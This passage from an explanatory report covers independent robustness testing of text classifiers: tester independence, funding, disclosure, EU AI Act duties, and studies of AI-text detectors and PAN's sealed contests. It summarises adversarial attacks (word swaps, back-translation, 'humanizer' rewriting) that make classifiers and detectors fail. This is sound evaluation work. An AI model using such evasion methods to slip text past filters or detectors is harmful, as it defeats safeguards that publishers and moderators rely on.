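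Technical independence means that the testers form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Suppose the vendor gives the university group a script that corrects the spelling of reviews before sending them to the classifier. If the group tests the misspelling "flims", the classifier receives "films" and the attack appears to fail. IEEE allows shared tools where a separate version would be too costly, but requires the testers to check that the tools do not hide errors. The group could send a few misspelled reviews without the script and compare the answers with those it gets through the script.

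Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the testing and decides what to test, how and when. It must also be free to report its findings to the developer and the programme's managers at the same time, without the developer's approval. The vendor would breach this by telling the group to leave out sarcastic reviews on the grounds that nobody writes that way, or by insisting on approving the report before the cinema chain reads it.

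Financial independence means that the developer does not control the testing budget. If the developer supplies free query credits and stops renewing them after the classifier performs poorly on the first 300 reviews, the analysts cannot finish the test, even though no one has made them change their results.

An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. This made the office managerially independent but not financially independent, because the programme provided part of its money for checking the software.

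IEEE also grades whole arrangements by their independence. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation does the checking and has all three kinds of independence in full. In the "internal" form, other staff at the developer do the checking, and all three are weaker. The "embedded" form has the least of each, because the checkers work alongside the developers and the development group controls their assignments. "Embedded" has a different meaning in current AI policy. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed in their companies are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues still worry that evaluations on the companies' terms will become normal, and point to early tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

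US Air Force representatives told the National Research Council that the further a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. This delay is a serious drawback of independence when software is still under construction. It matters less for a finished classifier, where the main purpose of testing is to inform a buyer.

### How far the developer may be involved

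Few tests match one of IEEE's forms exactly. The table below lists common kinds of developer involvement, roughly from least to most worrying. A sealed model is a packaged copy of the classifier that the analyst can run but not inspect.

| What the developer does | What this puts at risk | When the test can still count as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The analyst may misunderstand the product or lose access | Whenever the analyst has no conflict of interest |
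| Hands over a sealed model | The copy may differ from the product on sale | If the analyst can compare its answers with the product's |
| Answers factual questions | Technical independence, if the answers turn into advice | If the exchange is in writing and the analyst publishes it |
| Pays | Financial independence | If the fee is fixed in advance and does not depend on the result |
| Approves the report | Managerial independence | Never |

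The order is approximate. A fixed fee that the vendor pays in advance to a neutral party may do less harm than a series of friendly phone calls about which attacks are fair. Several kinds of involvement can also occur together. For example, pymetrics funded the study of its hiring software, and some of its employees were co-authors.

Vendor approval of publication ranks last because it can undo every other safeguard. If the vendor can block publication, readers see only the reports it allowed, so even an excellent test has the same weakness as a result the vendor selected itself. A right to comment before a fixed publication date gives the vendor the same chance to correct mistakes without letting it block the report.

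### Who pays and who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues take their main warning from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient, and securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings. A classifier vendor that both chooses and pays its tester gives the tester the same incentive.

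Under this proposal, companies would still pay for evaluations but would not choose the evaluators. They would pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would select the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The rule on failures protects the vendor from an analyst who is paid for each adversarial example.

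Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but a voluntary one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, would bring together the first members and provide the first money. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up because it needs no legislation, but companies could also leave it, perhaps after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to refill the trust.

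A test of one text classifier may not need a fund. TextFooler made an average of 87 queries per sentence in the BERT test described earlier, so attacking 1,000 sentences would take about 87,000 queries, or $87 at a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand. Longer reviews need more queries, and paying people to check the altered texts could easily cost more than the queries, but a buyer or a university could often afford the whole test. The cinema chain is a sensible payer because it will suffer if the classifier fails. It may also hope for a low score to bargain with, so the plan and the archive should be as open to inspection as they would be if the vendor had paid.

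Paying for the test does not give the analyst control over the service. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the published joint tests of an international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who had the authority but not the control never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The distinction still matters in practice, because a provider can withdraw credits it has given. Adan and colleagues therefore class such credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, while they class a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period.

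### Secret or public test texts

Keeping the test texts secret prevents the developer from tuning the classifier to them, but it also prevents anyone else from checking whether the analyst labelled them correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has chosen blind test data for a programme of independent model evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Forum AI also keeps its test sets private.

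For a single test of a hosted classifier, the analyst can keep the texts secret until the results are final, then publish the texts if copyright and privacy allow. Readers can use the published hash to confirm that these are the texts the analyst chose at the start. Keeping the texts secret for longer would give little protection against the vendor, which has already received all of them through its endpoint.

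The choice is harder for an analyst who wants to compare ten vendors over several years, because publishing the texts after the first test would help the other nine prepare. One compromise is to publish a random tenth of the texts, so that outsiders can judge the labelling, and let a second independent group inspect the rest in confidence. Before testing a vendor again, the analyst would still have to replace any texts that had gone through that vendor's own endpoint.

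### Advance notice

A vendor told about a test in advance can grant permission, correct a misunderstanding about the product and warn its security team not to block the account. But it also has time to raise a threshold or prepare a special version. An analyst can get most of the benefits of advance notice by agreeing with the vendor on a period of several months in which testing may happen, without naming the day or the account. If the terms of service already permit the test, the analyst can test as an ordinary customer and contact the vendor once the results are final.

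How long the analyst should wait before publishing depends on how much harm the classifier's errors could cause. A misread film review harms almost nobody, so three weeks for the vendor's reply is enough. If the classifier filters scam messages, publishing the exact wording that gets past it could help scammers. The analyst could then publish the overall figures on time and hold back the working examples for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while the vendor repairs the filter. Other people cannot fully check the result until the examples appear, so the deadline for releasing them should not depend on the vendor's consent or on whether the repair is ready.

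### Permission to test and protection for testers

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database comparison displeased Oracle in the 1980s. Terms of service can also obstruct a test less directly, by banning automated queries, attempts to get around a filter, or use of the service to study how it works. A search for adversarial examples may look like all three to the company running the endpoint.

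The analyst should read the vendor's terms before opening an account and keep a dated copy. If the terms forbid the test or are unclear, the analyst can ask for written permission that covers automated queries, deliberately altered texts and publication without prior approval. The enforceability of a ban depends on the country and the contract, so the analyst should get legal advice before ignoring one. If the vendor refuses permission, the analyst can report the refusal. Buyers will then know that the robustness claim has not undergone this test, although the refusal does not show that the classifier is fragile.

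Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This risk has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The promise is of little use to an analyst unless it covers account closures as well as lawsuits, because a closed account can end a test within minutes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, support safe harbours for third-party evaluators, as did participants at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Both discussions are mainly about large general-purpose models. The argument also applies to small classifiers, but an analyst cannot assume that a vendor has made this promise unless it is in writing.

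### Reporting the flaws

An analyst who finds a serious weakness may need to tell others besides the vendor. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A spam filter that lets almost anything through after a single synonym swap meets this definition, but one odd answer about a film hardly does.

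Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The four that belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about those companies' own products, while the other eight accept reports about any system. Nine of the 12 allow public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The number of required fields on the forms ranges from 4 to 20.

Many classifiers share a parent model, so a weakness in one may exist in others. Someone who had found a flaw in Workado's detector, for instance, would have had good reason to tell the students who fine-tuned the model. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, so that reporters don't have to fill in a form for each. Any report should include the classifier's version, how the analyst accessed it and the exact texts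 used, because the developer cannot reproduce the failure without them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some classifiers to be robust, but seldom requires an outsider to test them. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a text classifier is high-risk depends on how it is used. A classifier that filters job applications will generally count as high-risk, while one that sorts film reviews will not.

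Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. They must cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, have protection against adversarial examples. The instructions for use must state the systems' accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and prescribes no attack or query budget, so two providers could both claim to comply after tests of very different strength.

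Article 43 of the Act determines who checks compliance. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a job-application classifier assesses its own system, as do providers in most other high-risk areas listed in Annex III. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider must use an outside assessor (a "notified body") unless it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products. The developer's own evidence is therefore often enough to show that a text classifier meets the Act's requirements. A buyer who wants an independent test will usually have to ask for one in the contract.

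These high-risk obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them by amending the Act, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Anyone who has to apply Articles 15 and 43 should work from the amended wording, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up against the original. In the United States, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028, but that law concerns catastrophic risks. None of the US measures that Kalkar and colleagues list is specifically about text classifiers.

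Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By that update, they had published only one of these standards, which covers providers' quality management, so developers and analysts still have no official EU standard for testing a classifier's robustness.

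## Three ways to get access, with a study of each

There is no official standard, so the analyst has to design the test, and much of the design depends on how they get access to the classifier. If the developer has published the weights, the analyst can download the classifier and run it privately. If a company sells access, the analyst can open an account and pay for each text. A developer can also give a test organiser a sealed package to run on texts the developer has not seen.

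| Route | What the analyst controls | What the developer can influence | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The model copy, texts, attacks and number of queries | Which model to publish | Computing time, no fee per query | High for anyone who keeps the same files |
| Purchased service | The texts and the timing | The model, its threshold, the price and the account | A fee for every text | Low, since the vendor can replace the model |
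| Sealed submission | The texts, the run and the scoring | The package until the deadline, and whether to enter at all | Servers and staff time for the organiser | High if the organiser keeps the packages |

Testing a downloaded classifier is still black-box testing as long as the analyst only sends texts and reads the outputs. The main drawback is that the published model may not be the one the company sells. According to the FTC, though, the detector Workado sold was a public model, so a customer who knew this could have tested it for free.

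### Downloaded weights: twenty classifiers from Hugging Face

In January 2024 Hugging Face hosted 45,688 text classifiers, and the 20 most popular accounted for 86% of a month's downloads. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, attacked 20 of the 45,688. The figures are now out of date, but the study still gives a good idea of what an outsider can do with public weights.

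Qin and colleagues studied how fine-tuning an already fine-tuned classifier affects its robustness. They looked for pairs of an upstream model and a downstream model built from it. Many developers leave the field for the upstream model blank, so the researchers used ChatGPT to extract the upstream model's name from the downstream model's description. ChatGPT was right for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand. They kept only pairs in which both models had declared training data and at least 30 downloads in a month. This left ten pairs containing 18 different models, because three pairs shared an upstream model.

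They then added the most downloaded classifier and the most reused one, for a total of 20. The count is slightly off because the model they name as the most downloaded already belongs to one of the ten pairs. Their own tables also list another model with more downloads. The 20 models are fairly popular and well documented, so their average does not estimate the average for all 45,688.

Qin and colleagues ran six attacks on 100 reviews from each of four English collections, three of films and one of Amazon products, which makes 2,400 combinations of text and attack for each classifier. Three of the attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, are the ones that Wang and colleagues used on BERT. HotFlip uses gradients to choose which characters or words to change. SCPN paraphrases a sentence with different grammar, and the last attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks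 trained against each other, to produce texts close to the original.

Only HotFlip needs gradients. TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS need only the classifier's scores, so an analyst could also run them against a paid service. Qin and colleagues read the classifiers' outputs through Hugging Face's online interface, but HotFlip still required the weights.

The average attack success rate was 52.70%, and the averages for individual classifiers ranged from 30% to 78%. TextFooler and PWWS succeeded most often, and TextBugger and the GAN attack least often. The choice of review collection made little difference to the success rate.

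Fine-tuning usually made matters worse. Qin and colleagues report an average increase of "12.60%", but they calculated it by subtracting the upstream model's success rate from the downstream model's, so the unit is percentage points. All eight pairs with BERT-type models became easier to attack, by 16.84 points on average. The other two pairs used ELECTRA, a different pretrained model, and became harder to attack. If 12.60 is the average over all ten pairs, the two ELECTRA pairs must have changed by an average of

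$$\frac{10 \times 12.60 - 8 \times 16.84}{2} \approx -4.4 \text{ points}.$$

Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA's pretraining helps. ELECTRA learns to spot words that another network has swapped into a sentence, and a word-swap attack makes similar changes. That is plausible, but two pairs are too few to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task.

The test texts did not suit all the classifiers' tasks, which is a problem for the whole study. Every text was an English review, but the 20 classifiers included detectors of hate speech and suicidal posts, a Spanish harassment detector and Japanese sentiment models. A film review has no obvious correct label for most of these. The two largest increases, of more than 30 and more than 35 points, came in pairs where the downstream model had a new task. In one, an English hate-speech detector became a Spanish harassment detector,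 and in the other, a financial-sentiment classifier became one that sorts text by environmental, social and governance topics. Part of the apparent loss of robustness may therefore come from a mismatch between the reviews and the new task.

Qin and colleagues also define the success rate unusually, as the share of all altered texts that the classifier gets wrong. A review that the classifier already misclassified before it was altered can therefore count as a successful attack, which tends to raise the figure. The reviews also came from the training portions of the collections, which some of the sentiment models may have been trained on. So the 52.70% is decent evidence that these classifiers gave unstable answers on English reviews, but much weaker evidence of how often they would fail at the tasks they were built for.

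Qin and colleagues also checked whether weaknesses carry over from an upstream model to its downstream model. They give the share of successful examples that carried over as 71.3% in the introduction but 78.57% in the results. Ordinary test texts succeeded against the downstream models 58.24% of the time, so by the second figure, knowing what fooled the upstream model added about 20 percentage points. They don't make clear whether the same altered text fooled both models or whether the same original text could be attacked successfully on each.

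If altered texts that fool one model also fool another, an analyst can save a lot of money. Someone testing a paid classifier built on a known public model could search for failures on the public model, where queries are free, and send only the successful texts to the paid service. Any text that also fools the paid classifier is a real failure. But if few do, that is only weak evidence that the paid classifier is robust, because the search targeted a different model.

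### A purchased service: three paid detectors and an open one

Detectors of machine-written text are among the few fine-tuned classifiers that anyone can buy by the query and that matter a good deal to the people whose writing is checked. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained in 2020 on the output of its early model GPT-2. Both work at the University of Chicago. In the first version, released in August 2025, they listed funding from the university and a Google research programme and declared no conflict of interest.

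Their corpus had 1,992 human passages from before 2020:

- 1,000 excerpts from novels
- 300 news articles
- 200 blog posts
- 200 Amazon reviews
- 192 résumés
- 100 restaurant reviews

Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage on the same topic and at about the same length, for a total of 7,968 AI passages. To test the detectors' robustness, Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection.

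The first two columns of figures in the table below use a threshold of 0.5. The ranges for missed AI text cover the four language models, and the ranges for StealthGPT cover models and genres.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% | 26–77% |
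| Open RoBERTa | 95.03% | 0.5–1.8% | 15–95% |

The open detector missed little AI text only because it labeled almost everything as AI. Its failure is weak evidence about open detectors in general, since it was trained on the output of a much older model. Among the paid services, GPTZero missed less undisguised AI text than Pangram for three of the four language models. When the text was disguised with StealthGPT, GPTZero missed roughly half or more of it in most genres, while Pangram was hardly affected.

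Jabarian and Imas also calculated the best threshold for each detector in each genre, meaning the one with the largest gap between the share of AI texts flagged and the share of human texts flagged. Pangram's best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. At its best thresholds, Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human texts in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI texts. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same texts they used to measure these errors, and no customer could have known the thresholds in advance, so the figures at a fixed threshold are the better guide.

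Very short passages were harder. On texts under 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human writing, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI refused some of these texts because of their length, so Jabarian and Imas left it out. The worst short-text figures are for news written by Claude Opus 4, where Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero 44%. But all the news rates are multiples of one ninth, so they probably rest on nine passages, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four. One of the short AI passages that the researchers print as examples is a chatbot's refusal to write the requested text, which is a poor test of a detector.

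### A cap on false accusations

A school that accuses students of cheating cares more about false accusations than about missed AI essays. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that a detector's user first cap the share of human texts it may flag, at 0.5% for example. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. Comparing the thresholds themselves would make little sense, because a score of 0.9 from one company need not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

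At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of the AI text, depending on which model wrote it. OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of it. At a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9%.

GPTZero's leap came from about 14 human passages, 0.71% of the human passages tested, which it flagged at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. These must have had very high scores. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine false flags, and raising the threshold enough to clear the other five also cleared every AI passage. With 14 false flags in 1,992 passages, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so GPTZero may be within the cap. A cap is a sound idea, but this corpus is too small for one as strict as 0.5%.

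The same caution applies to Pangram, which wrongly flagged none of the 1,992 human passages. Its true error rate on such passages could still be as high as about 0.15%, or one in 660. Half of the passages were excerpts from novels. These excerpts averaged nearly 1,000 words and were easy for Pangram to classify, so a university that mostly checks short answers should expect more errors.

Buying access was cheap. At the fees that Jabarian and Imas list, running all 9,960 passages once through the three paid detectors would cost roughly $1,900. A search for adversarial examples that makes 500 calls per text could cost about $11,500 with Pangram and $28,700 with GPTZero for 1,000 news articles. StealthGPT rewrote each text once and got no feedback from the detectors, so catching its rewrites is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding such a search.

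The researchers could not control the detectors' training data. Their human passages came from public collections, which the detectors may have been trained on. This is a realistic worry. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) describes building a detector with training texts that included Yelp reviews, and tuning its scores partly on CC-News, a collection of news articles. Jabarian and Imas drew on both sources. Nobody outside the three companies knows whether their detectors were built with them too.

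No one can repeat the test exactly either, because a vendor can change a hosted model without notice. The research group Epoch AI ran a new test of the same three paid services, using the versions available in June 2026. Epoch collected 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 human authors. It also had newer language models write passages in two ways, from a basic prompt and in imitation of a particular author. It used each service's own verdict at the default setting, which is what a customer sees.

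The detectors missed almost none of the basic AI texts. When the models imitated an author after seeing five samples, Pangram missed 10% of the 297 texts, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. Scientific passages were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated an author. These figures count a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

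On human writing, Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, while OriginalityAI flagged 19 of the 495 passages, 16 of them fiction. In the Chicago test, OriginalityAI had flagged a smaller share of human text than GPTZero had. The two studies used different texts, versions and thresholds, so the reversal has no single explanation, but a buyer in 2026 who relied on the 2025 ranking could have chosen badly. Epoch's OriginalityAI plan did not include an automated interface, so the researchers uploaded the texts through the website and rescored two failures by hand.

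### What an average says about one text

Publishers have started to use Pangram to judge individual writers. In October 2026, after a journalist accused the winner of a literary prize for African writing of using a language model, the linguist Emily Bender objected to how people cite the detector's accuracy (*Pangram is not an oracle*, 2026). Accuracy depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the test, and it can hide a large gap between the two error rates, as it did with Workado. Bender therefore wants to see both rates.

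Bender found that Pangram's website often gave only one of the two rates. One case study reported that the detector caught 998 of 1,000 texts by a Google model, and another that it flagged none of 25,996 student essays. Bender distrusts the second result because a perfect score often means something has gone wrong with the test, such as test texts leaking into the training data. She also criticises a case study headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence was Pangram's own scores for the stories.

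Her complaint about one-sided reporting does not apply to Jabarian and Imas or to Epoch, who reported both rates and still found that Pangram made few errors. The leak she suspects is harder to dismiss, because both studies used human texts that had long been public.

Her larger point concerns what a low error rate means for one accused person. Suppose a detector catches 98% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, and a competition uses it on 10,000 entries. If 100 entries are AI-written, it catches 98 of them and flags about 50 human writers, so a third of the accusations are false. If 1,000 are AI-written, it catches 980 and flags 45 human writers, so about 4% of the accusations are false. The same detector's share of false accusations therefore depends on the share of AI entries, which the organisers do not know.

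The average may also come from the wrong kind of writing. The human fiction in the Chicago corpus was English novels from before 2000, and a zero error rate on those is a poor guide to the error rate on a contemporary short story by an African writer. This is another case of distribution shift, and the resulting errors harm the writer.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has defended the general approach by saying that language models build arguments more uniformly than people do. But according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, he also described the detector as essentially a black box that cannot provide detailed reasons for flagging a text. An accused author therefore has no reasoning to dispute. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, wants publishers to disclose their methods and always give authors a chance to defend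 themselves. That seems the least a publisher should do. A high score is a reason to ask for drafts and notes, but a publisher who treats it as proof of AI writing has misread what the tests measured.

### A sealed submission: PAN's detection contest

PAN is a workshop series that has run contests on authorship and text analysis since 2007. It usually asks competitors to submit their software, whereas most machine learning contests give them the test texts and ask for their answers. Competitors upload the software to a platform called TIRA as a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and the organisers run it themselves. PAN has received more than 1,100 submissions this way since 2012 (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, *Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026).

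Under the rules of PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the submitted container runs in a sandbox with no outside connection, so it cannot send the test texts to its developer or query another model. It receives only an identifier and a text, and must process each text separately. It returns a score from 0 for human to 1 for AI, with exactly 0.5 for undecided cases.

In 2025, 24 teams submitted detectors. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*, describe a test set of about 5,400 texts, mainly nineteenth-century fiction, essays and news. The teams had training texts from similar sources, but the organisers held several kinds of material back:

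- texts by OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini models, which appeared nowhere in the training data
- news texts from the previous year's test, which PAN had never openly shared
- essays whose human authors had tried to hide their own style
- AI texts that the organisers had disguised, for instance by telling a model to write like a seven-year-old or by running its output through a paraphrasing program called DIPPER

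A partner workshop, ELOQUENT, recruited other teams to write texts that would fool the detectors. Its organisers chose 22 human texts, including a chapter of a novel, a scam letter and part of the Maastricht Treaty, and had ChatGPT summarise each one. The teams then used language models of their choice to write new texts from the summaries. They had no way to query the detectors, so they could not search for failures as TextFooler does.

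The best detector scored 0.989, and the organisers' best baseline scored 0.922. Each score is an average of five measures rather than an accuracy. The measures include a version of accuracy that allows for undecided cases (C@1), the chance that the detector scores an AI text higher than a human one, and how close its scores for the texts are to the truth. The organisers calculated the measures separately for each subset of the test and then averaged them, so a small subset counted as much as a large one.

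Dominik Macko's team won with a fine-tuned language model of 14 billion parameters. Part of the training data had letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, and the team chose the final version by testing on outside data in seven languages. The detector flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of AI texts. Its one serious weakness was text paraphrased by DIPPER. It missed 42% of these texts, though DIPPER often produced garbled text that few people would want to use.

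The runner-up scored 0.929, barely above a baseline that only counts words and short phrases. Bevendorff and colleagues write that eight teams beat this baseline, but the eighth, called "hello-world", has the same figures as the baseline in every column, so seven is the fairer count.

A useless detector can also get a high combined score. One submission labelled every text as AI-written and still scored 0.870, above one of the organisers' better-known baselines, because most of the test texts were AI-written. When reading a leaderboard like this, it helps to check the two error rates before the ranking.

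### The texts written to fool the detectors

The detectors were probably tested on 13 sets of 22 texts from the ELOQUENT teams. The abstract gives that number, but the body lists only ten experiments by five teams. The organisers' table of test data shows 285 AI texts from ELOQUENT, one short of the 286 in 13 sets and far more than the 220 in ten. The body's list probably omits three sets.

The hardest set in the list came from a team that had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate its text from English into Hindi and back. The set had an error score (1 minus C@1, so higher means harder) of 0.63, and the detectors missed 62.5% of its texts on average. The same team's first attempt at the method scored 0.28. Another team's back-translations scored 0.62, and texts from a model asked to write as a particular persona scored 0.08.

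The ELOQUENT part of the contest also contained mistakes. A scoring error, since corrected by the organisers, made every detector look worse in an early draft. The organisers also report that the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of ELOQUENT's 22 human texts on average, and attribute this entirely to two of them, the treaty and an introduction to language models. Two texts are only 9% of the 22, so they cannot account for the whole figure, and at least one detector flagged all the human texts. A sealed contest keeps developers from influencing the test, but readers still depend on the organisers to score it correctly.

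The o1 texts were easy to detect, although the organisers had earlier found that model's writing much harder to detect. They suspect that training texts from a related OpenAI model helped, or that 300 texts were too few. Hiding a model's name from the developers does not guarantee that its texts will be unlike their training texts.

### What the 2026 contest adds

Thorat, whose detector came second in 2026 with a score of 0.974, reports that the best score was 0.975. The organisers ran the 2025 winner on the new texts as a baseline. It scored 0.968, and only two of the new entries beat it. The main advantage of keeping sealed packages is that organisers can test an old detector on new texts without its developer adjusting it first. Most of the 2024 packages are also open to the public, according to *Overview of PAN 2024* (2024).

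Thorat's results also show why test texts need to be held back. One of his three detectors scored highest on public validation texts from the previous year, at 0.993, but lowest on the hidden 2026 test, at 0.882. It could still tell AI texts from human ones, and gave the AI text a higher score in 98.9% of pairs. But its scores had shifted, so the fixed threshold of 0.5 was now in the wrong place. If Thorat had tested only on the public texts, he could reasonably have recommended this detector.

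The sealed route has its own biases. Developers choose whether to enter, so a vendor that expects a poor result can stay away. In 2025 teams could submit more than one detector and the leaderboard showed only the best, which favours luck, just as publishing the best of several tests does. The platform can also fail, and in 2025 server trouble led the organisers to extend the deadline by three days (PAN, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*).

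### Which route suits which claim

If the claim is about a product on sale, the analyst should normally buy the product. Buying it is the only way to test the threshold, preprocessing and model version that customers get. A cinema chain could check the advertised claim "92% accurate" in a day, using new, privately collected reviews and the vendor's default settings. The result holds only for the dates of the test, so a contract that runs for years should allow for repeat tests.

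Testing a claim that a classifier withstands deliberate attack takes many more queries, so fees and account limits start to matter. The film-review claim in the previous section allowed up to 500 calls for each review. Testing 1,000 reviews could therefore take up to 500,000 calls, or about $1,900 at Pangram's fee for a short product review. A buyer might pay that once, but probably not for five different attacks. If the weights are public, the analyst should download them and search for successful attacks as thoroughly as time permits. If not, the analyst can ask the vendor for a sealed copy and compare a few hundred of its answers with those of the paid service.

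Sealed submission is the best choice for ranking several developers' classifiers, or for testing a claim that a classifier will handle kinds of text its developer has not seen. The test texts stay hidden, so the organiser can use them again next year. Sealed submission requires an organiser with servers and staff, and developers willing to enter, so it is more practical for a trade association or a research group than for a single buyer.

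Public weights are also well suited to testing a claim about a whole family of models, such as "fine-tuning makes classifiers easier to attack", because the analyst can compare each model with the one it was fine-tuned from. Paid services rarely allow this. The test texts have to suit the task of every model compared, and in the Hugging Face study they did not.

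## Making sure which model gave the answers

A company that sells access to a classifier can replace the model without changing the endpoint, so an analyst may publish one model's results under another model's name.

The vendor may retrain the classifier halfway through the test, or send some of the traffic to a cheaper model. A word filter may produce the answer before the text reaches the classifier. Someone may change the classification threshold. A vendor that recognises the tester's account may give it a better model than other customers get.

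### Perspective

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to measure the toxicity of language models' output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, sometimes without announcing it, and users could not ask for an older version.

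In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to Perspective affected published results. In February 2023, they rescored a well-known collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. The number of toxic openings (those scoring above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its own counts give 46%.

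Many of the changes look like corrections. For example, the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer model may well have been better, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

Rankings changed too. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had used Perspective to rate the output of 37 models as it added them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs in April 2023, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd. All four researchers worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models held the top places, which the rescoring hardly affected.

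Perspective is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close on 31 December, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will remain available after the closure, but new robustness tests will be impossible because nobody will be able to send Perspective an altered text.

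Other hosted classifiers also change. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) examined commercial prediction services and found significant shifts in 12 of 36 cases, including several where predictions got worse.

### What belongs to the thing under test

*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) proposes a protocol whose definition of an AI system includes the model's name, the serving route (the company and connection that deliver the model), the numerical precision, the settings, the limits on requests and the testing software. If two systems differ only in their route, the protocol treats them as different systems, and a score for one does not carry over to the other.

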